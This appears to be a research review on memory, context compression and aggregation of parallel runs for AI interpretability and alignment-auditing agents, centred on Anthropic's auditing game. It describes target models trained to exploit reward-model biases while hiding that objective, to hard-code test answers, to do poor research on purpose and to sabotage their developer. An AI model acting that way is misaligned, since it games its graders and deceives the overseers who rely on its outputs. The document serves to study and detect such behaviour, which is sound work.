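The closest parallel to this example is a simulated biology study, *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), in which agents had to find a hidden fault in an invented network of 20 genes. The agents could raise, lower or block each gene and observe what changed, much as an interpretability agent intervenes on a model's components. Where rival explanations existed and an experiment could separate them, agents ran such an experiment before giving a diagnosis in 91% of sessions. Only 30% of those sessions ended with the correct diagnosis.

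In one session, the agent tested gene G008 in three ways, and every result pointed to some other cause. Fourteen experiments later, it named G008 as the cause despite those results.

To find out why, Gogleva and colleagues gave seven models the experimental logs from 43 sessions, each log at most about 1,500 tokens long. When a log came with two possible causes and the result each cause predicted for every experiment, the models chose the right cause 88% to 100% of the time. Without the predictions, accuracy fell to 51% to 74%. The models could find the decisive result in the log but often couldn't work out what each cause predicted.

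Unlike a better memory, writing down what each hypothesis predicts before running the experiment might have fixed that, as long as the agent got the predictions right. The saved note in the patching example includes such a prediction, which makes the conflict easy to notice.

### What probably applies to interpretability

An agent that has a memory tool won't necessarily use it. GPT-5.5 ignored the tools in both ACM and MEMENTO. Newer models may be better at using them, and an interpretability team can easily check by counting the tool calls. If there are few, the software can require the agent to write a note after each experiment.

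Keeping the originals is also sensible, because raw results are often the only way to catch a misreading. RECON provides some support for this. Supermemory, which returns the original entries, scored 0.21 overall, compared with 0.11 for Mem0, which stores short paraphrases. The two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of returning the originals.

The choice of what to compress matters as well as how much. Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026) compared compression methods on programming tasks in *Beyond Token Savings*. With one Qwen model, summarising the whole history lowered the success rate by 11 points, whereas clearing only old tool results left it about the same as with the full transcript. Clearing may do more harm in interpretability, where an agent can recover a result only if it has saved it or has the resources to repeat the experiment.

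*What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) found that replacing the full history with a summary of observed facts one-fifth as long preserved performance. Agents completed 83% of tasks with the summary and 80% with the full history. Dropping old turns to reach the same length did worse. For interpretability, the equivalent would be to keep prompts, interventions and measurements and shorten the reasoning around them.

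### What remains untested there

None of these studies shows that ACM or MEMENTO would help an agent reach more correct conclusions about a model's internals. Zhang and colleagues say they haven't tested their note-taking beyond questions about books. ACM's training helped much less on a second kind of search, so it may help even less with patching experiments.

It is also unclear how well agents withdraw conclusions in a real research project. Suppose an agent finds at step 100 that its patching code has used the wrong layer since step 30. It has to identify every conclusion that relied on the faulty results, including any in its summaries. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, discusses two scientific systems that save failed directions as well as successes. Neither system's developers tested whether withdrawing a finding also corrects later findings that depend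 on it.

Interpretability agents are usually scored by comparing their final explanations with published ones. Haklay and colleagues point out that this ignores how the agent reached its explanations. Such scoring would therefore miss part of the benefit of better records. A useful test would give the same agent the same circuits and number of experiments, and vary only whether it had plain summaries, saved notes or original records it could retrieve. Researchers could then count correct explanations and check how often the agent submitted a hypothesis that its own results had contradicted.

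## Voting, selecting and synthesising across parallel runs

In an auditing game at Anthropic, pooling the reports of several runs raised an agent's solve rate from 13% to 42%. Other ways of combining runs add almost nothing. The gain depends on how often at least one run reaches the correct answer, and on whether the aggregator can recognise it.

### The arithmetic of repeated runs

Suppose an agent has to find a behaviour that someone trained into a target model, and each run succeeds with probability p. If k runs are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

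coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 30%, coverage is 51% for two runs, 76% for four and 94% for eight.

An aggregator that only picks among the runs' answers can't have a solve rate higher than coverage, because it has nothing correct to pick when every run is wrong. If it picks a correct answer with probability s whenever there is one, its solve rate is s × coverage. With eight runs, 94% coverage and s = 0.5, the solve rate is 47%. Picking one of the eight at random gives 30%, the same as doing a single run, which takes an eighth of the compute.

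A majority vote picks the most common answer. On a yes-or-no question, it helps only if each run is right more than half the time. With nine independent runs, the majority is correct 73% of the time if each run is right 60% of the time, but only 27% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. When there are many possible answers, the correct one can win with much less than half the votes, as long as the wrong runs disagree with each other. The table shows three hypothetical targets, with ties broken at random.

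| Imagined target | One run | Coverage of eight runs | Vote of eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong runs all give different answers | 30% | 94% | 77% |
| Half of all runs give the same wrong answer | 30% | 94% | 26% |
| No run can find the behaviour | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the second target, voting is less accurate than a single run, and adding runs makes it even less accurate. With twenty runs, the vote is right only about 15% of the time, although at least one run is almost certain to be correct. This could easily happen in interpretability if every run repeats a mistaken published account that the model remembers from training data.

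The third target might respond only to a trigger phrase that the agent never tries. A hundred identical runs would then have zero coverage, the same as one run. The developer has to make p positive by changing something, such as the model, the instructions or, as in a later test on AuditBench, the tools.

### Correlated errors

The formula holds for a single target with a known p. Across targets, p varies, so coverage grows more slowly than the formula predicts from the average p. If p is 60% on half the targets and zero on the rest, the average is still 30%, but eight runs cover only 50% of the targets instead of 94%.

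Real agents have lower coverage, the share of questions that at least one run gets right, than independent runs would. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, ran GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model, eight times on each of 150 difficult web-search questions from BrowseComp. A single run was right 27.4% of the time. If the runs were independent, each with that chance of being right, coverage would be 47% with two runs, 72% with four and 92% with eight. The measured figures were 38%, 49% and 59%.

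The result for two runs gives an estimate of how strongly their errors are correlated. If ρ is the correlation, then

chance that both fail = (1 − p)² + ρp(1 − p)

Both runs in a pair failed 62.1% of the time, which gives a correlation ρ of about 0.48 between their failures. When one run failed, another also failed in 86% of cases, compared with an overall failure rate of 73%. The runs didn't communicate, but they used the same model and tools on the same question, and some questions were too hard for that model with those tools.

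### How AggAgent searches the transcripts

An aggregator given only the final answers can't check the evidence behind them, but the full transcripts may not fit in its context window. GLM's BrowseComp runs averaged about 65,000 tokens, so eight of them would take up about four times its 128,000-token window.

AggAgent, which Lee and colleagues presented in April 2026, is a separate agent that searches the transcripts. It starts with the question and a few statistics on each run, such as the number of steps and the tools used. The transcripts stay outside its context window, and it has four tools:

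1. `get_solution` returns the final answer of one run or of all of them, so AggAgent can see where they disagree.
2. `search_trajectory` looks for a word or phrase in one transcript and returns up to ten matching steps. AggAgent can restrict the search to tool results, which leaves out the run's own reasoning.
3. `get_segment` returns up to five consecutive steps in full.
4. `finish` submits a new answer with the reasons for it.

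AggAgent is instructed to trust what a tool returned over what the run concluded from it, and to give one run with clear evidence more weight than many that only reasoned their way to an answer. Suppose five of eight interpretability runs report that a target model flatters its users. AggAgent could search their tool results and find that none of the five compared the target with an untrained version, while a sixth did and found no difference. A majority vote would accept the flattery finding, but AggAgent would have grounds to reject it.

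Few of AggAgent's errors occurred because its keyword search missed evidence worded in an unexpected way. Lee and colleagues examined 19 expert-level questions that AggAgent answered incorrectly even though at least one run of MiniMax-M2.5, the largest model they tested, had reached the right answer. AggAgent retrieved the right information but misread or ignored it in 13 cases, and failed to retrieve the evidence in only two.

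One round of retrieval gets much of the benefit. When Lee and colleagues searched the transcripts once and gave a model the best matches along with the final answers, the average score with GLM was 44.5%, compared with 47.9% for AggAgent. With MiniMax, the gap was only one point. Hiding the runs' reasoning from AggAgent lowered its score by 2.8 points with GLM and barely changed it with MiniMax. AggAgent can therefore work from experiments and results alone, which helps interpretability teams whose model provider doesn't release the reasoning.

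### AggAgent compared with votes and summaries

Lee and colleagues tested AggAgent on six benchmarks with three open models. Four benchmarks required short answers or lists, and two required long reports on medical or general research questions. The same model produced the runs and aggregated them.

The AggAgent paper compares its method with simpler ones. A weighted vote weights each answer by the confidence its run stated, while best-of-n takes the most confident answer. Two other methods have a language model write a new answer, either from the eight final answers or from summaries of the eight transcripts. These are the scores with GLM, in percent, and the average extra cost per question.

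| Method | BrowseComp, 2 runs | 4 runs | 8 runs | All six benchmarks, 2 runs | 4 runs | 8 runs | Added cost at 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 27.3 | 30.8 | 32.7 | 30.0 | 31.7 | 32.8 | none |
| Weighted vote | 35.8 | 43.9 | 50.7 | 33.2 | 35.9 | 37.6 | none |
| Best-of-n | 35.6 | 44.1 | 51.3 | 34.0 | 37.1 | 39.0 | none |
| From final answers | 35.8 | 45.3 | 53.3 | 33.0 | 38.8 | 42.6 | 0.3 cents |
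| From summaries | 34.9 | 46.2 | 55.3 | 31.4 | 36.8 | 41.2 | 4.1 cents |
| AggAgent | 37.8 | 45.8 | 56.0 | 39.0 | 42.6 | 47.9 | 0.5 cents |
| Best run, chosen with the answer key | 37.9 | 49.2 | 58.7 | 39.9 | 48.7 | 56.1 | |

A single run scored 27.4% on BrowseComp and averaged 30.0% across the benchmarks. The averages understate the two voting methods, because Lee and colleagues used the single-run score for benchmarks whose answers are lists or reports, which votes can't combine.

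On BrowseComp, majority voting gained only 5 of the 31 points available from eight runs. Weighting votes by confidence gained 23, which suggests that the correct answer was often in the minority but came from a run that reported high confidence. AggAgent gained nearly 29. It beat summaries by one question out of 150, so its main advantage over them on this benchmark is lower cost.

Most of AggAgent's lead in the overall average comes from the tasks that require long reports. On the medical questions, it scored 28.0% with eight GLM runs, compared with 15.7% for aggregation from final answers and 7.4% for summaries. On the four benchmarks with short answers or lists, its average lead over summaries was only 1.5 points. With MiniMax, taking the most confident answer came within 1.3 points of AggAgent on those four benchmarks, at no extra cost.

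An interpretability report is more like the long reports, since it may combine several findings with different amounts of support. Stated confidence had almost no relation to quality on those benchmarks, so best-of-n would be a poor choice there. However, the graders used lists of points a good report should cover, which may favour a report assembled from eight others, and a report on a target model can cover every point and still name the wrong mechanism.

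The eight GLM runs cost about 22 cents per question, including web searches, and AggAgent adds only half a cent. Across models, Lee and colleagues put its overhead at 5.7%, compared with 3.7% for aggregation from final answers and 41% for summaries. These figures exclude cached input, so they understate the cost of long transcripts. The runs are still the main expense. Going from two runs to eight roughly quadrupled the total cost and raised AggAgent's average from 39.0% to 47.9%.

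Better memory within each run adds to the gain from aggregation. About 15% of the Qwen3.5-122B runs on BrowseComp exceeded the context limit. When Lee and colleagues cleared the context each time it reached 80% of the window, a single run's accuracy rose from 40.3% to 46.5%, and AggAgent's accuracy with eight runs rose from 62.7% to 68.0%.

### Building a correct answer from wrong ones

AggAgent writes a new answer instead of choosing a run, so coverage isn't a strict limit on its score. Suppose a developer has trained a target model to recommend one brand of laptop, but only to people who write in French. One run reports that the model always favours the brand. A second notices that the model's recommendations change in French but attributes this to poor translation. A third reports that the model flatters users, although its transcript contains fifty English prompts where the model doesn't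 favour the brand. All three reports are wrong, but an agent that compares the transcripts has enough evidence to state the correct rule.

Lee and colleagues report that AggAgent sometimes answered search questions correctly by combining partial findings from runs that were all incorrect. This seems to be rare. When MiniMax aggregated eight GLM runs on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents, it answered 109 of 150 questions correctly (72.7%), while 108 questions had at least one correct run (72.0% coverage). When MiniMax aggregated its own runs on three of the search benchmarks, the listed failures account exactly for the gap between coverage and AggAgent's score. If that list is complete, AggAgent answered none of those questions correctly when all eight runs were wrong.

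Synthesis helps much more with reports, because each run can get a different part right. With two GLM runs on the medical questions, AggAgent's reports averaged 24.5%, while always choosing the better of the two originals would have given 21.3%. Lee and colleagues also tested a version of AggAgent that had to use one run's answer unchanged. This version was competitive on some of the search benchmarks but fell far behind on reports.

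Synthesis carries the risk that the merged report states a rule no run has tested, whereas a selected report describes a chain of experiments that one run carried out. In the laptop example, the aggregator should send matched prompts in French and English to the target before anyone relies on its conclusion. AggAgent can't do this, because its tools only read finished transcripts.

### When a model reads the full transcripts

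An earlier system, M1-Parallel, put the complete transcripts into the aggregator's prompt. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Each run used a small team of GPT-4o agents that could browse the web, read files and write code.

With three teams, M1-Parallel solved nine more tasks on average than a single team, at 2.5 to 3.4 times the cost. With five teams it solved eleven more. Giving the transcripts to GPT-4o worked better than a majority vote in many of the comparisons and no worse in the others, so the transcripts contained useful information that the answers alone did not. But this method still solved fewer tasks than an ideal aggregator that always recognised a correct answer would have. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had trouble spotting reasoning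 errors in long logs.

The choice of aggregator mattered more when the runs used a weaker model. With Qwen3-32B as both the run model and the aggregator, aggregation did no better than a single team, because Qwen's long chains of reasoning confused it. Replacing only the aggregator with GPT-4o clearly improved the results. AggAgent was less sensitive to this choice. When MiniMax replaced GLM as the aggregator of GLM's runs, the average rose by only 0.7 points, perhaps because AggAgent doesn't have to read everything at once.

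Zhang and colleagues also tried to make the runs less alike by asking for a different plan each time. On the easiest GAIA tasks, this approach solved fewer problems and took longer than generating plans independently from the same prompt. Some plans contained unnecessary steps that served only to make them different. Asking for different plans may therefore do little to reduce correlated errors.

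In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) also found a gap between having a correct answer and choosing it, across a wider range of tasks covering search, programming, reasoning and tool use. More runs produced at least one correct answer on more tasks, but the agents consistently failed to turn all of that gain into correct final choices.

### What a union does to false findings

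An audit often has several correct findings, so the aggregator can report everything that any run found (the union) instead of choosing one finding. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) tested this by having five models look for defects in 50 bioinformatics tasks from the BIXBench benchmark. Each model compared a task's instructions with its reference solution, scoring method and computing environment. Independent experts had already revised 17 of the tasks, and Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 issues.

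The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 13 of the 24 issues (54.2%), while the union of all five models' findings included 20 (83.3%). If the models had missed issues independently, the union would have included about 23. One issue, an ambiguous definition of "frequency ratio", was missed by all five models even when Tu and colleagues counted partial matches.

Using different models may have reduced the overlap in errors, but the experiment doesn't show by how much, because Tu and colleagues didn't compare the five models with five runs of Opus. Repeated runs of one model would probably have produced some of the gain.

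The coverage formula applies to false findings too. Suppose each of five independent runs has a 50% chance of reporting a real issue and a 10% chance of reporting a particular false one. The first two columns of figures show how often each would be kept under three rules. The last column gives the results of the BIXBench audit.

| Keep a finding if it comes from | Real issue survives | False finding survives | Known issues found in the audit |
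|---|---|---|---|
| Any run | 97% | 41% | 20 of 24 |
| At least two runs | 81% | 8% | 15 of 24 |
| At least three runs | 50% | 1% | 11 of 24 |

In the audit, accepting only findings reported by a majority of the models would have caught fewer known issues than Opus did by itself, while accepting findings from any two models would have caught slightly more.

The union also produced 383 findings to check, including duplicates, while Opus alone produced 66. Of the 383, 272 didn't match any expert revision. An unmatched finding isn't necessarily false, because the experts missed some defects too. For example, all five models noticed that one reference solution silently drops two samples, which the expert review hadn't flagged.

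Tu and colleagues reviewed all 272 findings and judged that 24 pointed to strong possible defects. Those 24 described five distinct problems. The other 248 were mostly scoring complaints with no demonstrated effect, objections to defensible scientific choices, and requests for information that was already available or made little difference. The review took less than an hour because each finding cited the relevant lines of the task.

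False findings would take more work to check in interpretability. Someone who doubts that a task names the wrong file can open the task and look, but checking a claim about an attention head may require a new experiment. A sensible compromise is to keep the findings from all runs as leads, start by testing those that several runs support, and report only the ones that pass.

### Several short runs or one long run

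Eight runs use roughly eight times as many tokens as one, so comparing them with a single run of normal length doesn't show whether running in parallel is the best use of those tokens. In a fair comparison, the single run has the same total token budget.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, compared one run that had the whole budget with ten runs that had a tenth of it each, using six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The ten runs were scored by coverage, which gives credit if any of them succeeds. Dividing the single run's score by the ten runs' coverage gives the share of available correct answers that an aggregator would have to select to match the single run.

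| Benchmark | Total tokens | One run | Coverage of ten runs | Selection needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medicine) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 64% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 69% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 91% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 96% |

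AggAgent's scores on Humanity's Last Exam were 73% of coverage with GLM and 83% with MiniMax. At those ratios, splitting the budget would help on the first two benchmarks and hurt on the other three. This estimate is rough because Lee and colleagues used different models and a different selection of questions.

Splitting the token budget across parallel runs helped most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, which don't require the agent to work in a computing environment that changes as it goes. Ten runs overtook one at about 23,000 total tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the other three benchmarks, an agent has to spend many tokens before it can make progress, and ten runs needed at least 5 million total tokens to overtake one on TerminalBench, 9 million on FrontierMath and 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. An interpretability run that has to load a model, write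 code and build on earlier experiments is probably more like these three.

Newer models gained less from splitting on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, but McFadyen and colleagues tested only twelve problems there. Models from late 2026 may make even better use of a long run.

At much larger budgets, long runs eventually stall. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens on problems where a program scores every attempt. They compared each agent's progress with what it would gain by starting over and keeping the best result. If all attempts come from the same distribution, the best of n attempts beats the best of m others with probability n/(n + m), because the highest score is equally likely to come from any attempt. On the Elo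 scale used in chess, this is a gain of

400 log₁₀(n/m)

or 400 points for every tenfold increase in attempts. Several of the agents improved faster than this at first, but all four had fallen below it by the largest budgets when Liu and colleagues pooled the problems.

On a shape-packing puzzle, the agent Kimi Code dropped below the line after 38 million tokens, which suggested dividing 100 million tokens among about three sessions. Three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points (equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons) and ten short sessions by 355 (about 89%). On a machine-learning research benchmark, a split chosen in the same way also beat both one long session and many short ones.

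Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits to an approach early and then uses its tokens to improve it, even when a different approach would be better. Parkhamchuk and Payne's feature-explaining agent did the same. A new run gives the agent another chance to start well, without the accumulated history that seems to make agents lose correct answers. In Li and colleagues' tests, agents made to keep working sometimes failed tasks they had solved with a smaller budget, though random variation between runs accounts for part of this.

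Smaller comparisons also favour extending a single run before adding parallel ones. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model solving competitive programming problems scored higher at every token budget when it refined one solution than when it made separate attempts. At 160,000 tokens, the scores were about 0.49 and 0.45. Once the gains from refining a single solution levelled off, refining each of several attempts gave the best results. *SWE-Lego* (2026) found a similar pattern in software repair, comparing methods at equal waiting time rather than equal tokens. Longer runs worked better up to about 100 to 140 turns, after which it was better to do several runs and have a verifier choose among them.

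Voting can be a poor substitute for longer reasoning when each step depends on the last. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this with Gemma 3 on long sequences of simple operations. A majority vote over short answers improved accuracy only slightly, while using the same number of tokens for step-by-step reasoning improved it substantially. *WybeCoder* (2026), which covers programs with machine-checked proofs, reports that the best split depends on the total budget and possibly on the model's training.

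These results support giving each interpretability run enough budget to finish a serious investigation and starting another when progress stalls. Liu and colleagues could tell when progress had stalled because they had a score after every attempt, and they used the same score to pick the best session at the end. An agent studying an unknown behaviour has no such score, so a team would first have to measure solve rates at several run lengths on target models whose hidden behaviours it already knows.

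## Anthropic's investigator agent, alone and with pooled reports

In 2025 Anthropic tested two agents, one after the other, on a model with a known hidden objective. The first is an investigator that works alone for hours, and the second pools the reports of many investigators. Anthropic published the results that July in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, by Trenton Bricken and colleagues.

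An alignment audit is a systematic search for undesirable tendencies in a model, such as flattery or a hidden goal. Human auditors can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an agent can replay it with no memory of earlier attempts. Its developers can therefore measure how often it wins and how much each tool contributes.

### A target that exploits its graders

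Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a post about the game, explains that the reward model learns to imitate human judgement. The imitation is imperfect, so a chatbot can earn high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do this on purpose and to hide it.

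*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the target as a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained in two stages. It was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford paper that lists 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models, including a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught it to act on 47 of these biases without revealing why.

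An auditor wins only by finding the root cause, which is that the target learned about the reward model's biases from its training documents and exploits them to get high scores. An auditor can easily come close and still lose, because the odd behaviours look just like those of a model that has absorbed a faulty reward model's preferences without any knowledge of them.

Four teams of human researchers played the game without knowing the answer. The three with access to the training data found the hidden objective.

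### The agent's tools

The investigator agent can talk to the target, search its training data and inspect its activations through a sparse autoencoder. In Anthropic's example, the autoencoder leads the agent to suspect that the target recommends bottled water too often, and the agent then confirms this.

Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. Semantic search finds passages in the training data by meaning instead of exact wording, and the interpretability tools may have worked similarly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the 2025 agents could win with an autoencoder trained on the target's own data, but failed with one trained on a collection without the Oxford documents.

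Each run takes three to eight hours, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Boyer's (2025) reading-group slides about the study. The agent keeps track of its work with a memory tool, which lets it create, edit and delete text files outside its context window.

### Notes from a run of 781 turns

Anthropic released the transcript of one run that it labels a win. The transcript has 781 turns, with each tool call or comment by the agent counted as one turn. In this run, the agent used conversation and data search but no interpretability tools.

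The agent created an investigation log before it asked the target any questions. The target behaved oddly almost at once. It answered "What is 2 + 2?" with "4.0", a question about the weather with film recommendations, and a question about the time with the population of the United States. The agent added these themes to its log at turn 20.

By turn 31 the agent's explanation was that the reward model had probably favoured this kind of content and the target had learned to supply it. The agent kept this explanation until turn 126, when a search of the training data returned more than 175 passages about such biases and led it to the Oxford study. It changed its conclusion and, at turn 140, submitted a report that traced the behaviour to the invented research and listed 30 behaviours.

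At turn 141 the agent started again by looking for its notes, apparently because the software had cleared its context. It found five files totalling about 17 kilobytes, or 4,000 tokens, and opened four of them. Two still contained the abandoned explanation. The agent had corrected the heading and opening paragraph of one but left a section of evidence for a biased reward model underneath, and it had not corrected the other at all.

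The agent still reached the right conclusion, probably because the first file it opened began with a warning in capital letters that its original explanation had been wrong. The file also contained an instruction not to assume that the biases came from a real reward model. The software that runs HyVE, the circuit-explaining agent, provides a similar safeguard by adding rejected hypotheses to the next prompt. Anthropic's agent had to think of writing such warnings itself, and it did so in only some of its files.

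The notes were a poorer record of the evidence. The agent had seen some of the behaviours in conversation and only read about others in the training documents, but it listed them together. The wording of some entries shows their source. For example, the agent wrote that the target "penalizes" English loanwords in Hindi, which makes sense for a reward model scoring an answer but not for a chatbot writing one. Since the target's training covered only 47 of the 52 biases, an agent that copies them from the documents may report behaviours the target doesn't have.

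Shortly before its first report, the agent had also deleted three files, including one named `alternative_hypotheses.md`. After the restart it submitted a second report and then, apparently in response to a prompt to keep going, decided not to settle for its existing findings. At turn 152 it put a version of the rejected explanation back on its list of ideas to test.

The diagnosis got worse over the rest of the run. The agent found false chemistry, atomic numbers and political asides in answers about beekeeping, coin collecting and sewing. It decided that research on reward models could not explain behaviour in these subjects, although a model with a habit of adding atomic numbers will do so whenever a metal comes up, including in a conversation about coins. In its final report, the agent blamed a coordinated mass of fabricated content covering nearly all human knowledge, including the Oxford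 study.

That report lists 139 behaviours. The invented paper contains only 52 biases, so at least 87 entries must be duplicates, side effects or mistakes. The agent had explained the root cause better at turn 140, less than a fifth of the way through. Parkhamchuk and Payne's feature-explaining agent also had trouble stopping at the right time.

### Why single runs fail

A single investigator won 13% of the time under what Anthropic calls realistic conditions. Anthropic says the agent tends to fixate on early hypotheses and, unlike human auditors, has trouble keeping track of what it has done and learned over a long investigation. Boyer adds that the agents often didn't page through long tool results and that it was hard to get them to use some of their tools.

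Better notes should help the agent maintain state, but they can make fixation worse. When the agent in the released run lost its context, it read its files and wrote a new report within nine turns, with the same root cause as before. The restart did no harm because the files by then contained the right answer. If it had come at turn 100, the agent would have read its own case for a biased reward model and probably kept pursuing that explanation.

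A separate run starts without those notes. To deal with fixation, Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings, which raised the solve rate to 42%.

### What the super-agent receives

Boyer calls the outer agent a super-agent and says it starts with ten randomly chosen reports. The figure of ten comes from Boyer's slides; Anthropic's introduction to the study mentions many parallel agents and an "outer agentic loop" but gives no number. The introduction also doesn't specify whether the super-agent can question the target and search the data itself or only reads the investigators' reports.

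A single investigator or the super-agent wins only if its report identifies the correct root cause; a long list of symptoms isn't enough. Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches*, a software vendor's account of the study, gives a win rate of 10% to 13% for single runs with realistic tools and the same 42% for the super-agent.

### How good is 42%?

If the super-agent does start with ten reports, and each has a 13% chance of being right, the coverage formula gives a 75% chance that at least one is right. An aggregator that always picked out a correct report when there was one would need only about four reports to reach 42%. The super-agent's 42% therefore looks poor for ten runs, although it is more than three times the rate for a single run.

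Correlated errors may not explain the result, even though they lowered coverage so much in Lee and colleagues' web searches. Those questions varied in difficulty, whereas Anthropic's game has one target that is equally hard for every investigator. If the runs start from the same state and don't communicate, the 13% already reflects the mistakes they tend to share. Ten such reports should contain a correct one about 75% of the time, unless they came from runs with different tools or instructions.

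The super-agent therefore probably received a correct report much more often than it gave a correct answer. If it could succeed only by identifying a correct report, it did so about 56% of the time when it had one (42/75). If the single-run rate is 10% instead of 13%, coverage falls to 65% and that share rises to 64%.

Shared mistakes can still make the correct report harder to recognise. On average, only 1.3 of the ten reports are right. Suppose all the others blame a biased reward model, the explanation the agent in the released run tried first. The table gives the expected solve rate for several hypothetical aggregators in that case.

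| How the aggregator decides | Expected solve rate |
|---|---|
| Follows the majority | under 1% |
| Picks a report at random | 13% |
| Accepts the right answer only if at least two reports contain it | 38% |
| Recognises any correct report | 75% |

The super-agent's 42% is close to the figure in the third row. It may have rejected the Oxford study when only one investigator mentioned it and accepted it when a second did. This is a guess, and other ways of weighing the reports could produce the same figure. If the wrong reports agreed as often as this example assumes, the first row shows that the super-agent can't have been taking a simple vote.

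A correct report can also be hard to recognise because of how it is written. The final report of the released run mentions the Oxford study, but only as one of four sources of fabricated content, followed by a list of 139 behaviours. An aggregator could reasonably take the main finding to be that the target's training data was full of false information.

The super-agent may also have solved some cases on its own by combining clues from wrong reports, as AggAgent occasionally did. If s is the chance that the super-agent wins when at least one report is right, and g is the chance that it wins when none is, then

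0.42 = 0.75s + 0.25g

If the super-agent is no better than an ordinary investigator when all ten reports are wrong, g is 13% and s is 52%. If the ten wrong reports contain enough clues for it to win half the time, s falls to 39%. So the more often the super-agent won without a correct report, the worse it must have been at using correct ones.

An agent with access to the training data should be able to check a report in this game easily, because one search for the Oxford study would return the documents. The search can't prove that the documents caused the behaviour, but it would distinguish a report that found them from nine that didn't. If the super-agent could search the training data, it either didn't search enough or didn't see what the results meant. If it couldn't, giving it that ability might raise the solve rate more than adding runs would.

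### What the comparison leaves open

The two solve rates come from unequal amounts of work. At three to eight hours each, ten investigations take 30 to 80 hours of agent time, plus the super-agent's own time. The released run suggests that a single investigator might not use that much time well, but it is only one run.

With pooling, the super-agent needs about 24 runs for each correct conclusion, while single investigators produce one correct report for about every eight runs. But a team with eight separate reports still has to work out which one to believe, and the super-agent is meant to do that for them. Its conclusion is wrong 58% of the time, so a team would want to check it before acting on it.

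Changing the tools may help as much as pooling. In a part of the slides about different sets of tools, Boyer gives 44% as the highest share of runs that found the root cause. He also says the agent did far worse when its interpretability tools drew on data from all three stages of training (pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning). The 44% therefore probably comes from single investigators under easier conditions, where someone had already narrowed down where to look.

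Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it used for the test. It took steps to avoid overfitting but acknowledges that the results may be unrepresentative. For instance, prompts that encourage an agent to search the training data would help in a game where the answer is in that data. Tuning could have raised either solve rate more than the other, so its effect on the comparison is hard to predict.

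The grading may also have been too strict, so some of the losing reports may have deserved to win. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the 2025 grader gave too little credit to reports that used the target's activations instead of its training data to establish its knowledge of the biases.

All these figures come from one target model with one hidden objective. Ten runs would add little on a target that was much easier or impossible for the same agent. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) has since introduced 56 target models covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour.

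### Hundreds of conversations and a human reader

The 2025 study also introduced an agent that leaves the final judgement to people. It does breadth-first red-teaming, which means trying many ways to provoke bad behaviour instead of pursuing one hypothesis in depth. The agent holds hundreds of conversations with the target in parallel, each starting from a written suggestion of what to try.

In the test Boyer describes, the researchers gave each of ten target models an odd behaviour through its instructions. The agent tried 255 suggestions twice each, making 510 conversations per target, and a filter kept the 60 that looked most concerning. The agent exposed seven of the ten behaviours, but Anthropic notes that it also produced many transcripts that were only possibly concerning, which a human has to review.

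This arrangement avoids some of the problems of a long run. Each conversation is a separate attempt, so the agent doesn't need to remember what happened in the others, and a bad idea spoils only the conversations that start from it. But someone has to read the transcripts before drawing a conclusion, and at five minutes each, 60 transcripts take five hours.

The numbers are larger in real audits. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) used a breadth-first agent to produce thousands of simulated interactions with the two companies' models. This was the most labour-intensive part of their assessment. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a later open-source auditing tool, started with 111 suggestions and 14 models. One conversation for each combination makes 1,554 conversations, which would take a person about 130 hours to read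 at the same speed.

More conversations don't help the agent find a behaviour that it never provokes or recognises. Boyer reports that the researchers also ran the investigator with only its chat tools 50 times on each of the ten targets. It failed to identify two of the behaviours: hard-coding the expected answers to pass programming tests, and deliberately doing poor research. If all 50 runs missed one of these, the chance of finding it in a single run is probably below 6% and may be zero.

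*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2026 audit that showed how much a human reader can add. The audit tested Anthropic's usual methods on five models. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and two were harmless. A human working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and didn't accuse either harmless model.

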